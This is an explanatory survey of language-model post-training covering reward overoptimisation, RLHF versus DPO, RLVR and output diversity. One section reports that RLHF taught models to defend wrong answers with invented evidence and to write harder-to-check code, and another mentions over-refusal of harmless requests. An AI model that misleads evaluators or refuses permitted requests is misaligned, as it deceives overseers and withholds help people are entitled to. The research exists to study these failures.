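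Studies of sycophancy are hard to compare because they measure it in different ways. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and point out that none of this research tests whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. It may also be sensible for an assistant to change its answer after an objection if the user is likely to know better.

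Preference training can also make a model too cautious. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributes such faults to vague instructions given to the people who compared responses. It had GPT-4 itself classify responses against a written rubric and used the results as an additional reward, both for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones.

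### Optimising the reward too far

If a reward model has such biases, more optimisation against it should eventually make responses worse. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had contractors compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation improved the policies' summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted more gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

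Measuring the whole curve this way would take a vast number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised responses against the second model while tracking the gold score. They did this both with reinforcement learning and by picking the best of many samples. The distance from the starting policy is $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, and for reinforcement learning the gold score followed

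$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the second reward model and the amount of data it learned from. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The score is back where it started at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and has lost all its gains by 148. A developer who watches only the learned reward would see no sign of the peak.

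A developer can't tell from the formula where to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

DPO follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

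### Persuading people of wrong answers

Gao's method can detect a gap between the reward model and the judge it imitates, but not a mistake that both make. To detect shared mistakes, researchers need tasks with known answers, so they can compare what is correct with what people approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

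They applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter models that had already gone through SFT. For the questions, they tried two reward models: one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had tested each program with only two or three simple cases, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. That makes the programming experiment RLVR with a deliberately weak check. People still did the final evaluation in every case, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

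| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before PPO | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after PPO | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after PPO. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before it. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty reasoning. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

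Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens properly, so the experiment shows what happens when people can't check the answer. Many contractors who compare long or technical responses are in a similar position. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might have earned its reward by learning to solve more of the problems.

Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of the change inside the model. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, which had detected sabotaged code almost perfectly in models that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On models given ordinary PPO training, the probe did no better than chance. It may have been measuring the wrong thing, or these models may have no internal marker that separates a misleading answer from an honest mistake.

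### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new rests almost entirely on evidence from RLVR. Yue and colleagues began it in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each try,

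$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often raised success on the first attempt, but that with many attempts the base model caught up and sometimes did better.

The two curves can cross when training makes a model more reliable but less varied. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

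Later measurements on mathematics mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RLVR and right after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that RLVR raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concluded that RLVR "does not expand" what a model can do, but one run can't support such a general conclusion. The drop in pass@64 may also amount to a single problem, since solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give the same two figures.

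*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a large family of these reinforcement learning algorithms cannot improve a base model that never produces a correct answer, because every attempt earns the same reward. The survey also reports that distillation from a stronger teacher, usually done by SFT on the teacher's answers, does raise pass@k at large $k$. This evidence suggests that SFT adds abilities and reinforcement learning selects among them, which is the reverse of the usual account.

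The replies accept the proof but question how often its condition holds. A model that fails every hard problem may solve some after training on easier ones, which gives it correct attempts to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues on this basis for training on problems in a planned order. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the idea in a controlled setting where the pretraining coverage was known. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's when pretraining had covered the task only lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do, but not on tasks that pretraining had covered well. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no such gain on standard mathematics and coding tests.

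Agents that use tools are a clearer exception. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied how many attempts an agent had and how many steps it could take in each. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result for mathematics. Training had shifted the agent towards strategies it already used sometimes, and it improved mostly in how it combined the information it had found.

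A method that only reweights what a model already does can still extend what the model can do, though the survey treats this as impossible. If a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing them all is about one in $10^{15}$, so no realistic number of attempts would produce the solution. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 8%. The model can then solve the task in practice using only steps the base model could already take, and much of the disagreement is about whether to call this a new ability.

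*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* traced the internal features that changed during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It attributes the effect of short training mainly to formatting and reports a modest gain in reasoning after longer training. The trained model's arithmetic depended on a few features. Removing them sharply lowered its accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain, so the improvement must also have depended on other changes.

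These results apply only partly to RLHF. RLHF also has nothing to reinforce when no sample is better than the rest. But people can nearly always prefer one response to another, even when both are wrong, and training then moves the policy towards whatever quality they preferred, which in Wen's experiments was persuasiveness. Human comparisons are likely to build ability only where the people making them can tell which answer is right.

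## Why a reward model and fresh samples can beat fitting the comparisons directly

RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons and uses it to score newly sampled responses, whereas DPO fits the policy to the comparisons directly. RLHF often produces the better model, which is surprising because its extra steps can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. The reward model can't hold more of that information than the comparisons it learned from, and no person judges the new responses. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that processing data can't create information. Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why RLHF still often does better, and other researchers dispute parts of their explanation.

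### When both routes lead to the same policy

Any policy can serve as a reward model if the log-probability it gives a response counts as the response's score. Suppose that reward models and policies can express exactly the same scores in this sense. Swamy and colleagues prove that in this case

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^{i}\mid x^{i}) - \log\pi(y_l^{i}\mid x^{i})\big)$$

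The left side is RLHF with a fitted reward model $\hat r$. It replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, $H(\pi)$, which is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. The right side fits the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO would without a reference model.

In the proof, fitting a reward model and fitting a policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so both give the same function, and $\hat r$ is the log-probability under the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then finds the policy closest, by reverse KL, to the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. That distribution is the directly fitted policy, so RLHF produces the same policy as direct fitting.

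The result holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible responses. It also doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as both methods use that model's loss. Its other conditions are demanding:

- Reward models and policies can express the same functions.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage, and for simplicity the proof treats each optimum as unique.
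- In the version with a reference model, which covers DPO proper, the network can represent the policy that would be best among all conceivable policies.

### Offline and online DPO on the same data

Swamy and colleagues tested whether a gap remains when the two routes differ as little as possible. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon's project, using about 92,900 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, with one linear layer added, and learned from the same comparisons. The offline route was ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. In the online route, the SFT model generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst as a pair. Both routes used the same optimiser and settings, so only the training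 pairs differed.

GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts, and the researchers repeated training with three random seeds. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about that size on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO without new human judgements also improved the model that offline DPO had produced. A second pass of offline DPO with the same number of training steps improved it less.

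This is a mild form of "online" training, because the model wrote all its samples in one batch before training on them. The experiment shows what a reward model and one round of sampling can add to DPO. It doesn't test PPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses during training.

### Coverage and other partial explanations

One rival explanation is data coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible responses the comparisons include. DPO's loss uses only the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly restrain the probability of any other response. RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses the current policy generates, so it also penalises drift on responses outside the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage than RLHF for this reason.

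Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three responses. The dataset holds one comparison, in which response 1 beat response 2. The reference model gives those two a probability of 50% each and never produces response 3. If the policy gives responses 1 and 2 the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $b$ is zero. A policy that gives response 1 only 10% and response 3 the other 90% therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't end with that policy, because the KL penalty for producing response 3 would be infinite.

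This example depends largely on the reference model giving response 3 zero probability, whereas a language model gives every response some probability. If the reference model gave response 3 even 0.1%, a reward model that fitted the one comparison could still score response 3 so highly that PPO would shift probability to it too. Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where the effect was milder. For one response that was missing from the comparisons, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept them rare.

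Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, to DPO closes only part of the gap, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks even though it has no reference model to stay close to. Swamy and colleagues also used the same regulariser in their own offline and online runs.

Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts by having the model also summarise the posts from the SFT dataset, and the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that more samples make a good policy easier to find even if they contain no new information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. If that were so, the added samples should have raised the win rate further.

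The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the comparisons with a narrower set, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose between them. Online DPO still improved the model produced by offline DPO, which counts against this explanation.

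In the same test, however, online DPO starting from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO with the narrow data. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online DPO did little more than relabel the SFT model's own samples. But online DPO also trained on the SFT model's samples in the main experiment, where it gained 10 to 12 points. In the narrow-data test, offline DPO learned from the starting model's own text too, so the origin of the text may account for much of the original gap. Offline DPO may also have benefited from the change in labels, from people's choices to those of GPT-4o, which also judged the results.

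Earlier researchers had suggested that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model was better even on familiar ones, predicting held-out human comparisons more accurately than a policy used as a reward model. A policy trained with DPO did worst. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many samples. This leaves the question of why a network would learn to score summaries better than it learns to write them from the same data.

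### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. Computer scientists call this a generation-verification gap. A Sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. It can learn this from some comparisons in which such routes are preferred to routes that fail. A model that learns the policy directly has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

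The same difference arises in text because the best choice of each token depends on what is likely to follow it. Suppose people want only that a summary mention a salary, which earns a reward of 1, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference model begins half its summaries with "After" and half with "My", and mentions the salary in 50% of those beginning with "After" and 10% of those beginning with "My". Reweighting by $e^r$ multiplies the weight on "After" by $0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86$ and the weight on "My" by $0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17$, so the best policy begins with "After" 61% of the time. The reward model only has to learn to detect a salary, while DPO also has to learn that "After" is a promising beginning, which depends as much on how the reference model tends to continue as on people's preferences.

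If simple reward functions take fewer comparisons to learn than policies do, splitting training into two stages helps. The comparisons only have to identify a reward model, and reinforcement learning then finds the corresponding policy. RLHF in effect searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further idealised conditions, RLHF finds whichever policy in the smaller set best fits the comparisons.

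This explanation holds only if training favours simple functions when several fit the data. Otherwise, a reward model built from the same network as the policy has no advantage, because it can express just as many functions. There is a good deal of evidence that neural networks do favour simple functions, but researchers disagree about why.

### Tests that remove the difference

If the explanation is right, using a reward model and fresh samples should have no advantage where judging is as hard as writing. Before testing this, Swamy and colleagues checked that summaries are easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

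They then cut the summaries to two words, which leaves almost no planning to do. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and chose the better summary in each. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO model by at most about one point.

The other test used a more complicated reward, which scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a human-written summary of the same post. To compute this score exactly, a reward model would have to store the human summaries, and a model that had stored them could copy them out. Online DPO did not improve the model, but a second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

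Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out the alternatives. There are few possible two-word summaries, so the comparisons cover a larger share of them, and the coverage explanation also implies a smaller gap. In the word-overlap test, a reward model has no access to what a person wrote about a new post, so its rankings would be poor and training on them should fail whatever causes the usual gap. The researchers never measured the complexity of a reward function or a policy. They claim only that they failed to refute their hypothesis, on one kind of task with small models.

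### Other reasons why reward models rank better

The accuracy of separate reward models is weaker support than it looks. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can learn to judge answers through its own probabilities without learning to write correct ones. DPO's implied reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability from the reference model's. Every correct answer can outscore every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$ and the reference model is correct once in a million attempts, the trained model can rank answers perfectly while being correct fewer than three times in a million.

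They confirmed this on a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point once and returning to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on computer-labelled pairs with the DPO loss, told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a valid one. A separate reward model told them apart 98.0% of the time.

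Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual difference in accuracy to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole response, which reflects meaning. The implied reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase. In one experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When the researchers reworded the answers, separate reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but implied rewards ranked about 2% correctly. On new examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, separate reward models were 75.2% accurate and implied rewards 64.6%. When the subject changed to mathematics and code, implied rewards were more accurate, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for separate reward models.

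These results remove one piece of support for the generation-verification account but do not refute its main claim. Razin and colleagues say the gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and suggest DPO's sensitivity to wording as another possible cause.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) provide more direct evidence that reward models learn simpler functions. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, they trained a DPO model and a separate reward model on comparisons with randomly flipped labels, starting from the same network and using the same optimisation. The DPO model memorised the random labels completely, while the reward model did no better than guessing. In practice, then, the two don't learn the same functions, and the equivalence theorem's first condition fails.

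*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which a reward model can need far fewer comparisons than DPO because the reward is simple. Responses have two tokens, and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the best reward model shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. DPO does worse because each token's implied reward mixes the true reward with the reference model's token probabilities, as in the salary example, and so depends on many features. The proof applies only to this task, and the estimator that achieves the best rate takes too long to compute in practice. The error of a practical estimator shrinks more slowly as comparisons are added.

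### How much comes from sampling

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, attribute online methods' advantage to on-policy sampling. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The online and offline versions had the same loss and differed only in the source of the responses. As in Gao's experiments on over-optimisation, a fixed "gold" model scored the results in place of people.

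On four public datasets of summaries and dialogue, the online version did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best result was also higher. The researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so poor tuning of the offline version can't explain the gap. The gap persisted with larger models and with a loss that didn't contrast pairs. Neither the breadth nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained it. Offline data that resembled the starting model's own output did help, which matches the result of Swamy's test with narrow data.

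Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling which response in a pair was preferred, yet wrote worse responses. This is compatible with Swamy's finding that accurate reward models give better results, because the two teams measured different things. A policy's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence of how well it will write, but accuracy matters in a reward model because its job is to select or score text that another model writes.

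Swamy and colleagues object that samples can't be valuable in themselves, because one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. That is true but matters little in practice, because the computation requires a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore rely on sampling to use what the reward model has learned.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the contribution of the reward model from that of fresh samples. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue, using a gold reward model in place of people. Iterative DPO, which repeats sampling and ranking over three rounds, reached an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for offline DPO. Their own method uses a reward model without any sampling. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the policy learns to match that probability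 instead of treating the preferred response as certain to win. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, which closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Repeated sampling probably explains the rest, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

### PPO against DPO

The algorithm also matters, and it differs between PPO and DPO along with the reward model and the sampling. Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, on tasks from dialogue to programming. They attribute DPO's weakness to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and the model's own outputs. They also attribute part of PPO's poor results in earlier academic work to how researchers ran it. The changes that helped PPO most were putting the credit for different responses on a common scale, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

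Their best-known result is weaker evidence about PPO, because the two systems it compares also differ in many other ways. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) widened the comparison to many datasets and benchmarks, and varied PPO's reward model and prompts. Shi et al. take the results to show that RLHF can beat DPO when it has a good reward model.

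### When the advantage shrinks or reverses

A bad reward model can turn the detour into a liability. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after flipping some of the labels at random:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DPO with the reward model's probabilities | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

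With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO produced a model that lost to the model it started from five times out of six. Iterative DPO treats the reward model's choices as certain, so it trains on the reward model's mistakes as if they were correct, and each round starts from the model the last round damaged. Training on the reward model's probabilities is safer because they reflect how uncertain each choice is. Even with clean labels, iterative DPO trailed offline DPO after its first two rounds and overtook it only in the third.

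Shi and colleagues derive a general version of this pattern for the case of unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, where only the limits of the networks matter:

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| **Reward model can't** | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

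They tested the theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. They suggest that the original DPO experiments, in which DPO beat PPO, may have used a weak reward model.

Offline training may also catch up with online training if developers change its objective. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) argues that on-policy samples help because they are closer to what people think the model is likely to write. The paper builds people's distorted sense of these probabilities into DPO and similar losses. Using offline data, the modified methods matched their online counterparts on tasks with and without checkable answers, and ran up to six times faster.

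Fresher samples don't always give better results. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that DPO with samples refreshed only occasionally could outperform fully on-policy DPO, provided that developers updated the reference model more often.

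## Generalisation, diversity and forgetting

The comparisons so far mostly tested models on prompts like those they had trained on. Models trained with SFT and RLHF can also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar prompts, how much their answers to a single prompt vary, and how much of their earlier ability they lose. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied the first two in models trained on human comparisons. The best-known later experiments, on changed rules and on forgetting, used programs to check answers, so their results apply only partly to RLHF.

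### Unfamiliar prompts

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the SFT model, which helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

One task was summarising Reddit posts. The team used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and the posts and human comparisons from Stiennon's project, and tested on news articles as unfamiliar material. The other task was following instructions. For this, the team used LLaMA models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project whose RLHF also relied on human comparisons. They tested these models on AlpacaEval, a mix of prompts from other datasets, and on new prompts that each asked for several things in sequence. One of these asked for a history of the Cold War, an explanation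 of its outcome and a discussion of its significance today. GPT-4 compared every response with a reference answer.

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. Best-of-16 did better still on summaries but worse than RLHF on instructions.

The RLHF models already scored higher on familiar prompts, so their higher scores on unfamiliar ones don't necessarily mean that they generalise better. The drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar prompts is a stricter measure, and it gave mixed results. Scores for all three methods fell by similar amounts from Reddit posts to news, and also on AlpacaEval. RLHF's score fell much less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions.

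The team also had people judge summaries of 25 inputs from each test set. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. These human judgements don't support an RLHF advantage on news, though the sample is too small to rule one out. The best evidence that RLHF generalises better is therefore the result on multi-step instructions, which only GPT-4 judged.

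The reward model generalised well from Reddit to news. It agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of the news comparisons, and people also agree with one another less about news summaries. Best-of-16 lost exactly as much on news as SFT did, which suggests that the loss came from the model writing the summaries, not the reward model choosing among them.

### Less varied answers

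To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They scored how many different word sequences the summaries contained and how far apart their meanings were, with higher scores for more variety. They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, gave these scores:

| Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, 16 summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
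| Meaning, 16 summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Word sequences, one summary each of many posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, one summary each of many posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The meaning score is 1 minus the average similarity between summaries, so the RLHF model's 16 summaries of a post were nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.94.

Kirk and colleagues also report mode collapse, a stronger effect in which a model's answers become similar even across different prompts, but their evidence for it is weaker. The RLHF versions of LLaMA and the smallest OPT model were slightly less varied across posts than the SFT versions, but the largest OPT model showed no difference. They found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, and suspect that their measures suit short texts but work badly on long answers.

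Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1, and found that stronger penalties gave less varied summaries, and generally worse ones. The formula for the RLHF optimum gives one reason to expect RLHF to reduce variety, but it implies that a larger $\beta$ should preserve more of it. At the team's main setting of 0.05, if one summary scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The trained policies must have been some way from the optimum, so the objective alone can't explain the loss of variety.

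Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with an SFT model, which may already have lost variety relative to its base model. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined the effect of SFT itself. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions and measured how much wording responses to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. On prompts for short stories, the overlap roughly doubled in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, which had already been post-trained by its developers and produced stories that overlapped a good deal even before this fine-tuning. On a second set of short prompts, the overlap rose in all six models.

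Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. The model may concentrate on common patterns in the demonstrations and neglect rare ones, and it may forget alternatives it learned in pretraining. To counter the neglect of rare patterns, they used focal loss, which multiplies the update for each token by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the demonstrated token. With $\gamma = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.03, while one with a probability of 0.2 gets 1.16. This is close to the reverse of dynamic fine-tuning, which learns least from the tokens the model finds unlikely. To limit forgetting, they used an existing loss called GEM, which discourages overconfidence. Their own loss, TOFU, combines the two. The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B, with another language model grading quality out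 of 5.

| Model | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| SFT with TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Much of the loss of variety is therefore avoidable when models learn to imitate demonstrations. The results are weaker evidence for the two proposed causes, because both remedies also make the model less confident in general. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that a model fully trained with GEM would match an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, but they argue that real fine-tuning stops well before that point.

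The stage that removes the most variety depends on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through their training. The version trained on long worked reasoning lost most of its variety during SFT, while the chat version lost most during DPO. A third version, which went straight from the base model to RLVR, kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety across tasks. In the chat version, however, RLVR removed 37% of the base model's variety on grade-school mathematics, where the reward favoured one dominant way of solving the problems. Models supplied the DPO pairs for Olmo 3, so these figures don't show how human preferences would affect variety.

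The effect of fine-tuning on variety also depends on the kind of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Why variety matters to later training

Variety in SFT data has a practical use when reinforcement learning follows. Algorithms such as GRPO learn nothing from a problem when every attempt at it earns the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

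$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they can learn from further training. Suppose each is right half the time. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its groups of attempts at a problem never mix right and wrong answers, so it can't learn from them. If it instead solves every problem half the time, 99% of its groups of eight attempts are mixed, and it can learn from those.

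Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether more varied demonstrations improve generalisation after RL. They selected two equal-sized sets from one pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a copy of Olmo 3 7B on each set, then gave both copies the same RLVR training. On puzzle types absent from the SFT data, the model trained on varied solutions was 16.9 percentage points more likely to solve a puzzle within eight attempts. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other model solved.

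Choosing varied solutions still helped when a single model, rather than several teachers, wrote all the candidates. It raised the average on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points, again with eight attempts. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions produced mixed groups on 54.7% of 64 problems, compared with 46.9% for the other model, a difference of five problems.

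### When the rules change

The slogan that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They tested models on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to use relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

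Each task had one version in text and one with images. The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. A program checked the answers, so the PPO stage was RLVR. The researchers also tested changes in appearance, such as red suits after training on black ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each change. For the changed directions, the percentage is of single steps rather than whole routes.

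| Task | Change in the test | Shared starting model | More SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Left and right | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Cities other than New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

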